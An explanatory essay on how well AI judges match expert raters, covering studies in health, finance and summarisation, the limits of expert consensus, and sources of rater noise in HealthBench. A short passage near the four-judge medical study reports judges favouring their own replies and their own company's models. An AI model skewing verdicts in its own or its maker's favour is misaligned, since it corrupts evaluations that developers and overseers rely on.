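*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge in dietetics and mental health. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 requests in their own field, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts on 64% of the requests in dietetics and 60% in mental health, or 68% and 64% when the prompt told it to act as an expert. Experts agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

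On these figures, the judge did worse than the experts, and the experts' random errors don't seem to be the main reason. Under the two-option model of such errors, if two dietitians agree with each other 75% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with each of them about 85% of the time.

The sample was small, though. The judge's overall percentages are all multiples of four, which is what one verdict per request would produce with 25 requests. If so, the expert prompt produced one more match in each field, and 17 matches out of 25 has a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 83%.

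The experts' written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would confuse or upset a client. GPT-4 agreed with members of the public on 80% of the same comparisons in both fields, so it seems to have judged answers roughly as a layperson would.

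GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested four later models as judges: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three experts with psychiatric training rated answers to 1,000 requests for mental-health support on seven attributes, using a five-point scale. The paper does not report how much the experts agreed with each other, so it can't directly test whether judges do better where experts agree. But researchers could easily take it as evidence that they do, because the judges did much better on some attributes than on others.

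The table gives each judge's ICC with the experts, using the version that ignores differences in strictness. The last column gives the variance left after the model accounts for real differences between the chatbots and for strictness.

| Attribute | ICC, lowest and highest judge | Chatbots' average expert scores | Leftover variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 3.07–4.51 | 0.024–0.064 |
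| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 3.32–4.76 | 0.042–0.056 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 3.62–4.60 | 0.021–0.033 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 3.20–4.72 | 0.040–0.079 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 4.07–4.89 | 0.012–0.047 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 4.08–4.89 | 0.028–0.042 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 4.46–4.96 | 0.012–0.018 |

Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may require expertise that the models lack. This may be true, but a simpler explanation for the low ICCs on safety is that the chatbots hardly differed. The experts gave nearly all of them high marks for safety, and ICCs are lower when the items are close in quality. For every judge, the table shows less leftover variance for safety than for guidance, so the low ICCs on safety don't reflect larger errors.

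This does not make them good judges of safety. Scores bunched near 5 give a judge little room to be wrong, and each ICC compares average scores for only nine chatbots, so the intervals are very wide (0.08 to 0.70 for o4-mini on safety). Because the scores are averaged over 1,000 conversations, a judge could also rank the nine chatbots correctly and still miss most of the rare answers that would put someone in danger.

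On empathy, where the ICCs were high, the judges ranked the chatbots much as the experts did, but their average scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher. As with the judge of business advice, a developer could rely on their rankings but not on their raw scores.

### Twenty datasets

Bavaresco and colleagues ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets, which is different from the JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used. The collection has over 70,000 items, with ratings of properties such as grammar, translation quality and toxicity. For some of the datasets, the team also estimated how closely one person's ratings match the combined ratings of the group.

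The published figures suggest that judges score higher where people agree, but there are too few datasets for more than a rough estimate. Across the six datasets with categorical labels that have a figure for human agreement, that figure correlates with GPT-4o's kappa at 0.80. Across the eight datasets with graded scores, the correlation is 0.62. The first correlation depends heavily on two datasets about the safety of conversations, where people agreed little and GPT-4o's kappa was below zero. Without them, it drops to about 0.3. Results on safety may partly reflect refusals, because models sometimes refused to rate sensitive material and the team replaced any invalid response with a random rating.

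The exceptions are large.

| Dataset | One person with the group | GPT-4o with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential strategies (kappa) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Persona Chat, categorical labels (kappa) | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries (kappa) | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Recipes (rank correlation) | 0.65 | 0.78 |

People agreed perfectly about inferential strategies, but GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.42. On recipes, people agreed less, and GPT-4o did better than a typical person. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that human agreement does not fully explain why the judges' scores vary so much.

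Some of the variation comes from the quality that the judge is rating. Every model's ratings of how engaging a text was correlated weakly with people's ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, while two open Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. A judge that works well for one criterion may therefore be a poor choice for another, even within a single evaluation. The models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is unfortunate because developers mostly use AI judges for the latter.

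All 11 models agreed better with non-experts than with experts on graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features that models also pick up. But experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the difference might come from the tasks. Szymanski and colleagues avoided this problem by showing experts and laypeople the same answers, and their judge also agreed better with laypeople. However, they tested only one judge on 50 requests.

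### When the judge does not know the answer

The most important counterexample comes from business and finance. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues asked whether judges can recognise correct answers to questions that have a definite answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. One question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and asks how the lease affects its accounts after nine months. The reference answer spreads the total evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the nine months.

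Six language models answered these questions, along with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. This produced 1,200 answers, 960 of them about finance. Three people rated each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the same financial professionals rated the finance answers. The raters could see the reference answers and were told to mark an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The team left out the 14% of answers on which the raters reached no clear verdict.

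Five of the models then acted as judges. In the main comparison, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the team could separate the questions the judge got right from those it got wrong. The figures are kappas between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
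|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were reasonably good on questions they could answer and poor on the rest. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on the questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on the questions it couldn't answer. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as a reference usually made its judgments slightly worse. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong. The small Qwen model with a reference was often a better judge than GPT-4o without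 one.

GPT-4o scored low on the questions that were hard for it because it lacked the right answers. The experiment largely rules out the explanation that these questions were also hard for the professionals, making their verdicts less reliable. All the figures in a row use the same answers and the same human verdicts, and only the judge's prompt changes. If the verdicts had been too noisy for a judge to match, GPT-4o could not have reached 0.83 with a reference.

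The result held when judges marked one answer at a time. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with one. These exact figures are less certain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

A reference helps only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had verified. The kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when the team deliberately put mistakes into the references. Checking a model's answer may therefore be almost as good as writing one, but using it unchecked is risky. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions.

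The study also shows that a definite answer does not guarantee high agreement among raters. The professionals had designed their questions to be unambiguous and had the reference answers, yet all three raters agreed that an answer was correct or incorrect in only 54% of cases across both sets of questions. In some of the other cases, exactly one rater chose "not sure". Long financial calculations are difficult to mark, and people make mistakes.

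Judges should lack the necessary knowledge less often as models improve. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and a stronger model would probably answer more. This fits Norman and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4o on objective questions, though not on MT-Bench. Some gap will remain, because developers also want to evaluate new models on the hardest questions available, which a judge is least likely to be able to answer.

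### Allowing for noise in the ratings

A fairer way to compare judges is to divide each judge's score by the highest score a perfect judge could expect. When judges are scored against individual raters, that ceiling is roughly the square root of the agreement between raters. The table shows the result wherever both the judge's score and the rater agreement are available. In the MT-Bench row for GPT-4o, the rater agreement is the estimate of 0.44 from the original votes, and the judge's score comes from Norman and colleagues.

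| Task | Judge | Between people | Ceiling | Judge with people | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers against a reference | GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 81% |
| Consistency of summaries | best of three | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 81% |
| MT-Bench preferences | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 68% |
| MT-Bench preferences | Qwen 3 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Fluency of summaries | three open models | 0.59 | 0.77 | low or negative | very little |

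GPT-4o appears in two rows, with a raw score of 0.73 for checking answers and 0.45 for MT-Bench preferences. People's agreement with each other fell even more sharply between the two tasks, so GPT-4o was somewhat worse than people at checking answers and about as good as people on MT-Bench. As a share of the ceiling, its score still fell, from 81% to 68%. Most of the drop in its raw score therefore comes from the noisier ratings, and the rest may mean that GPT-4o is further from people's shared view on open-ended preferences.

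That remainder is weak evidence. The formula for the ceiling is exact for correlations, but these figures are kappas and alphas, which also fall when a judge is stricter or more lenient than the raters. The studies differ in their scales, kinds of raters and handling of ties. The judge had a reference answer in the first row but mostly did not in the MT-Bench rows, which could account for the whole difference. Where people apply different standards, a judge's share of the ceiling measures only how well it predicts their average.

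A better test would keep the judge, the answers and the statistic the same and change only how much the experts agree. SummEval's two rounds of expert ratings would allow this. Kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. If the second round removed only random error, any judge's correlation with a single expert should rise by a factor of about 1.3 (√(0.71/0.41)). A larger rise would suggest that the experts had moved towards the judge's standard, and a smaller rise would suggest that they had come to agree on something the judge does not detect.

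## Why agreement among experts does not make them right

When the SummEval experts rated the summaries a second time and agreed more, they may have come closer to the right ratings or only closer to each other. Agreement is how similarly several experts rate the same items, skill is how well an expert performs over many judgments, and correctness is whether a single verdict is right. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as knowledge of a particular field, gained from experience or training, that leads to superior, reproducible performance. Agreement, skill and correctness can each occur without the others. For centuries doctors agreed that bloodletting was an effective treatment, but it harmed their patients. Weather forecasters are highly skilled, but one who predicts rain when the chance is 90% will still be wrong one time in ten.

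Studies that validate AI judges usually measure only the experts' agreement. They infer skill from degrees and job titles, and they treat the shared verdict as correct.

### Where experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs that regularly accompany whatever the expert is trying to judge, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

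A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers traced their judgments to specific cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

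Long-term political forecasting seems to lack such cues. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Kahneman and Klein cite, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler point out a different obstacle for hiring managers, who learn how the people they hired turned out but not how the rejected candidates would have done.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. The patients did fall ill, because he spread the disease with his unwashed hands. A colleague with the same habit would have agreed with his predictions, and the patients' illnesses would have seemed to confirm both doctors' judgment.

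Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different tasks. Those who found poor judgment had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, while those who found skill had studied fields such as physics. In the research he reviewed, livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers and accountants performed well, and stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and clinical psychologists performed poorly. Experts tended to do well where the subject matter was stable, the task was repetitive and feedback was available.

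Shanteau also lists agreement among experts as a feature that goes with good performance, so across fields it is some evidence of skill. It is only a rough guide because skill varies within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both his list of professions that perform well and his list of those that perform poorly. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven in this way.

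The clinical psychologists who compared chatbot answers with GPT-4 belong to a profession on the poor list. They may still be good at that task, because noticing that an answer could harm a client is different from predicting what a patient will do. But psychologists rarely learn how written advice affected a reader they never met, so they have had little chance to test their judgment of it.

Experts can also agree strongly but lack skill at a closely related task. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. According to Larrick and Feiler, sports experts are good at estimating the margin by which a football team will win, but they can't reliably predict which teams will do better than that estimate.

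### Testing skill without an answer key

If nobody knows the right answers, a natural way to test a professional is to compare their answers with their colleagues'. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, repeat an objection that David Weiss and James Shanteau had made earlier: people may agree on poor answers. The alternative that Weiss and Shanteau proposed needs only one person's ratings. A good rater should give different ratings to different items and similar ratings when the same item comes back. Their index, called CWS, combines the two:

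$$\text{CWS}=\frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

For a rater who scores each of $n$ items $k$ times,

$$\text{discrimination}=\frac{k\sum_i(\bar x_i-\bar x)^2}{n-1},\qquad \text{inconsistency}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2}{n(k-1)},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the rater's $j$th score for item $i$, $\bar x_i$ is the average score for that item and $\bar x$ is the average of all the scores.

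Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, each score four chatbot answers twice, from 1 to 10. Anna tries to judge whether the answers are correct, and her scores vary somewhat. Ben scores by length without realising it.

| Answer | Actual quality | Length | Anna's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | 50 words | 9, 7 | 2, 3 |
| B | good | 100 words | 7, 5 | 4, 5 |
| C | poor | 200 words | 5, 3 | 6, 7 |
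| D | worst | 400 words | 3, 1 | 8, 9 |
| **Discrimination** | | | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| **Inconsistency** | | | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| **CWS** | | | 6.7 | 26.7 |

Ben's index is four times Anna's, even though he ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, describing a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, because a rater can be consistent and discriminating about an irrelevant feature.

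This weakness could easily inflate an AI judge's index. For example, the small Qwen model that favoured answers in one position would look very consistent. If a judge always returns the same score for the same input, its inconsistency is zero, so its index is infinite as long as it scores some items differently from others.

Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. People's rankings by CWS correlated with their rankings by accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Rankings by closeness to the group's average response correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.70 and 0.89.

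Consensus outperformed the index designed to replace it, but these tasks suit consensus unusually well because everyone was aiming at the same target and their errors could largely cancel out. The index may be more useful where outcome measures are too coarse to distinguish between skilled people. *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members* (Weiss, 2007) found that, in simulated air traffic control, the index tracked improvement with practice better than counts of operational errors did, because experts make few such errors.

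Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, put much more trust in agreement. Their model estimates each person's knowledge and the right answers from the responses alone. Suppose person $i$ knows the answer to a question with probability $D_i$ and otherwise guesses, independently of everyone else. After a correction for lucky guesses, persons $i$ and $j$ should agree at a rate of $D_iD_j$. If the corrected rates for the three pairs among three people are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, those people must know 90%, 80% and 70% of the answers.

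Romney and colleagues' model works only if people agree beyond chance because they know the answer. If they share a false belief, the model counts it as knowledge. This matters less in anthropology, the field they designed it for. If nearly everyone in a village classes an illness as "hot", then "hot" is the right answer to a question about how the village classes illnesses. But their agreement doesn't show whether cold food cures the illness. Agreement can likewise establish the right answer for an AI judge that checks whether a letter sounds polite, but not for one that checks whether medical advice is safe.

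### Agreement from shared information

The gain in accuracy from a larger panel also depends on independence. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei) starts from the Condorcet jury theorem, which guarantees this gain only when reviewers judge independently and are more often right than wrong.

Suppose two fingerprint examiners each get 80% of comparisons right, independently. They agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Now suppose they are no longer independent, because the police tell both of them whom they suspect, and both go along with the police theory on half of the comparisons. If the theory is right on 80% of those comparisons, each examiner is as accurate as before, but they now agree 84% of the time. If the theory is right on only 60% of them, each examiner's accuracy falls to 70%, but they still agree 84% of the time.

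Adding examiners to the panel would also help less. If their errors are independent, a majority of five such examiners is right 94% of the time. If all five follow the police on half of the comparisons, and the police are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. A court that hears both the detectives and the examiners would also count the same information twice.

### Four AI judges and two clinicians

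AI judges may share such errors because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had four language models reply. A safe reply would acknowledge that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four AI judges from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) marked the 200 replies as appropriate or overconfident. Two independent clinicians marked 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

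The judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 on the full set, and the clinicians at 0.47 on their 50 replies. The clinicians' figure has a wide interval, from 0.24 to 0.68, but on these estimates the judges were the more reliable panel. The judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the replies, while the stricter clinician accepted 52% and the other clinician 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

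The published counts also show that the judges' errors were far from independent. The stricter clinician rejected 24 replies, of which GPT-5.5 accepted 17, Opus 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. All four judges accepted eight of these replies, when independent errors would have led them to accept about two. The more lenient clinician rejected 15 replies, and all four judges accepted five of them, when independent errors would have produced about one. Some of the replies may have been borderline, which would also make the judges err together. Whatever the cause, agreement among the four judges was much weaker evidence than it would have been if their errors were independent.

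Pooling the votes therefore did little by itself to improve agreement with the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 alone had a kappa of 0.26 with that clinician, and the panel reached 0.30 when only two of its four judges had to accept a reply. Requiring all four to accept raised the panel's kappa to 0.56, but Grok alone reached 0.55. These differences are uncertain with only 50 replies, but they suggest that unanimity helped by making the panel stricter, which one strict judge could do at lower cost.

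A mixed panel did guard against favouritism. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% that way. Afrasyab also estimated that judges tended to favour models from their own company, even after allowing for each judge's general leniency.

The AI judges agreed with each other most on the messages where they differed most from the human raters. Afrasyab, a physician, checked the shortened messages and found that some were still answerable or only asked for help with a text or an administrative task. On messages that did lack important information, the judges were unanimous about 88% of the replies, and they accepted over 25 percentage points more of them than the majority of the human raters (the two clinicians and Afrasyab). On the writing and administrative tasks, the judges were unanimous only 56% of the time, and the gap was 3 points. These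 groups are small and overlap in other ways. But if the human majority was right, an evaluator who took unanimity as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the judges most on the messages where they were far too lenient.

It may not have been. The study recorded no patient outcomes, so the stricter clinician may have been too strict.

### Where outcomes can correct the experts

Outcomes sometimes show that experts are wrong, so the argument from expert disagreement goes too far in assuming that only expert judgement determines the target for open-ended work. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case,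 even though they used only part of the information the professionals had.

If someone had validated those formulas by how often they agreed with the clinicians, the formulas would have lost credit whenever they were right and the clinicians were wrong. The same can happen to an AI judge. A judge that correctly predicts which programs will run, which forecasts will come true or which patients will recover deserves trust on those questions even if experts disagree with it.

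Outcomes are an imperfect standard too, because they often capture only part of quality. A program can pass all its tests and still be nearly impossible to maintain. Luck also affects outcomes. A good bet at poker can lose, so a judge of decisions needs many cases before wins and losses are informative. Finally, outcomes depend on what people do after the verdict. Larrick and Feiler note that an emergency physician rarely sees the long-term result of a treatment, which also depends on later care and the patient's behavior.

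Choosing which outcome to measure also takes expert judgement. A surgeon's patients may live longer but in more pain, and survival figures can't determine how much the pain should count. Weiss and colleagues describe how medicine may first evaluate a drug by whether patients survive, and later by physiological measures that a theory connects to survival. An AI judge that predicts such a measure correctly can still be wrong about survival if the theory is wrong. Still, experts who choose what to measure have less control over the target than experts who decide each verdict, because they can't choose the results.

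### Where no outcome arrives in time

Evaluators often have to judge work before its results are known. For example, a company may need to rank research proposals this week, even though the research may take years. In such cases, whether agreement among experts is evidence of quality depends on why they agree.

Suppose that half of the proposals are good and that five experts all approve one of them. If each expert is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the odds that the proposal is good are 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If instead all five apply the same rule, learned in the same training, and the rule is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as with one expert.

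Agreement from shared training is therefore still evidence, but it is only as reliable as the training. Medical training can be very good because students learn from thousands of past studies, far more than any doctor could repeat alone, and Larrick and Feiler regard such collective learning as a vital part of expertise. But the doctors who practised bloodletting also had shared training, so the value of their agreement depends on whether anyone had tested what they were taught.

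In *Consensus in Science*, Solomon (2001) argues that consensus has no special claim to rationality or truth, because science has often progressed without it. The history does show that science can progress without agreement, but agreement may still be evidence that a view is right. To rule that out, one would have to show that the views scientists agree on turn out right no more often than the views they dispute.

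Evaluators can also test the experts on questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) analysed studies in which experts estimated unknown quantities and also answered questions from their field whose true values were available or became available later. Researchers can then give more weight to the experts who did well, but this makes sense only if the differences between experts persist. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly scrambled the expert panels and found that chance could not account for the differences in performance in the original panels. A majority vote ignores these differences because it counts every expert equally.

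But the test questions must resemble the real task. In Afrasyab's study, the four models answered 92% to 96% of standard medical exam questions correctly. When part of the user's message was missing, the same models gave overconfident replies 8% to 33% of the time, according to judges from other companies. A panel of doctors chosen for their exam results might also be overconfident when information is missing, and their agreement would not reveal it.

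## Disagreement that better information or criteria can reduce

Equally skilled experts can disagree. Suppose two good doctors grade a chatbot's replies to patients by marking whether each reply meets a written criterion. Their marks could differ for at least four reasons.

- *Slips.* One doctor is tired and overlooks the sentence that tells the patient to call an ambulance.
- *Missing information about the case.* A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. One doctor pictures a toddler and rejects the suggested dose, while the other pictures a ten-year-old and accepts it.
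- *Vague criteria.* The criterion is that the reply should be "clear". One doctor takes this to mean short, and the other takes it to mean free of jargon.
- *Borderline quality.* The reply recommends an urgent appointment, but only in its last line. Both doctors notice the line, but only one thinks it is prominent enough.

A second look can catch slips, more facts can fill gaps, and better wording can fix a vague criterion. Disagreement about borderline replies is harder to resolve, because nothing is wrong with the case or the criterion. If two doctors each independently have a 95% chance of passing a reply, they disagree about 10% of the time, but if each has a 50% chance, they disagree half the time. So the same doctors using the same criterion will disagree far more about borderline replies than about very good or very bad ones.

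Careful experts who have all the facts and understand the criterion may still disagree because they hold different standards, which is a separate problem.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides disagreement another way. It defines noise as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same, and separates it into three parts.

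- *Level noise* comes from differences in overall strictness. Some doctors pass more replies than others.
- *Pattern noise* comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases. A generally lenient doctor might be strict about antibiotics.
- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who may judge the same case differently on Monday and on Friday.

Slips are occasion noise. Missing information mostly produces pattern noise, because experts fill the gap with different assumptions. A vague criterion can produce either level or pattern noise. An evaluator can correct for level noise by adjusting for each rater's strictness and reduce occasion noise by averaging several ratings from the same person, but neither method removes pattern noise.

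To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, a researcher has to show the same expert the same case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study that did this with pathologists and breast biopsies. When the pathologists saw a biopsy with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) for a second time, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If pathologists disagree with themselves this often, much of their disagreement with each other may be occasion noise too.

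### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations, provides an unusually large set of expert ratings for studying these causes. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the final score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

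To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians grade replies too, using 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. It measured agreement with the macro F1 score. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{both give the label}}{2\times\text{both give the label}+\text{only one gives the label}},$$

and macro F1 is the average of the two. It gives the rarer label equal weight, which matters here because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

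GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on a sample of 3,000 graded examples, they got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. Both of their scores use individual physicians' grades, so the comparison is fair. GPT-4.1 predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between the model and physicians. These figures are probably macro F1 scores for different themes rather than raw agreement, because physicians gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases overall. But 77% of verdicts were "met", so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their kappa was only about 0.37.

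Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the disagreement came from. They analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged against one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variance of the met/not-met labels as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
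| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The physician's share is level noise, and it is small, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians answer "met". Removing unusually strict or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly.

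The criterion being graded accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. It mattered more for whether a reply passed, since some criteria are harder to meet than others.

The most useful result relates disputes to uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations as having no uncertainty, "reducible" uncertainty from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, or "irreducible" uncertainty from medicine itself. The odds ratio compares the odds of a dispute in conversations with each kind of uncertainty to the odds in conversations with none.

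| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to how much the physicians agreed, perhaps because they were grading replies rather than choosing treatments. If the evidence for a treatment is mixed, doctors who would choose differently can still agree that a good reply should say so. But if the patient's age is missing, they may disagree about what the reply should have done.

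### Is the rest irreducible?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", because missing information explains only about 3% of the variance and nothing else they tried explains much more. Their results rule out some simple explanations, such as a few bad graders or a few contentious specialties, but they don't show that most of the disagreement is permanent.

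The 81.8% includes more than disagreement, because the model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the individual case. If one reply clearly recommends emergency care and another clearly doesn't, every physician will mark the two replies differently, and the model will count that difference as unexplained. The published figures allow a rough correction. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree about it. That chance is about 0.22, so disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or about 60%. Over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points therefore probably come from differences between replies that physicians agreed on.

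The data also can't show what kind of disagreement remains. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every dispute was one against one. Three more physicians might all have sided with one of the two graders, which would suggest the other had slipped, or they might have split. No physician graded the same case twice, so pattern noise and occasion noise can't be separated. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this, and suggest from the pathology results that occasion noise could be 20% to 40% of the residual. Case features wouldn't explain random slips, but averaging more ratings would reduce their effect.

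They also tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute, using the length and wording of the texts and numerical representations of their meaning. The best attempt had an AUC of 0.58, which means it would rank a disputed case as riskier than an undisputed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those features are therefore poor predictors, but the disputes may still have causes that the text doesn't record, such as what a physician assumed about the patient.

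The low percentages of explained variance are also a poor guide to how much better information could reduce disputes. Missing context explains only 3.4% of the variation in disputes, yet physicians disputed 28.0% of the cases with missing context, compared with 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty. If the two rates had been equal at 13.2%, total disputes in this part of the data would have fallen by about 31%. This estimate assumes that the missing context caused the extra disputes, but the conversations may have differed in other ways. For example, physicians may more often have had to judge whether a reply asked for the missing facts.

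Likewise, the small differences between criteria are weak evidence of how much disagreement better criteria would remove. If all 34 were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the disagreement, but rewriting all of them might remove a lot of it. Only experiments that change the information or the criteria can show how much disagreement is reducible.

### Supplying the missing context

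*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added context to users' vague, general questions in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For someone asking for a good laptop, these might establish that the person is a student on a small budget. With this context, agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases the ranking of two models reversed.

The main drawback of adding context is that someone has to choose it, and that reversal shows the choice can decide the winner. The paper also found signs that models' default answers suit users in rich Western countries better than others, so an evaluator who adds only familiar contexts could miss this bias.

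Adding context can also remove what the evaluation was meant to test. Real users will keep leaving out important facts, and a good chatbot should ask for them. Afrasyab's study tested this with shortened health messages. Restoring the missing half of each message might have helped the clinicians agree, but the study could no longer have shown whether the chatbots asked for missing information when they should. In such cases it is better to leave the message unchanged and specify how a good reply should handle the missing information.

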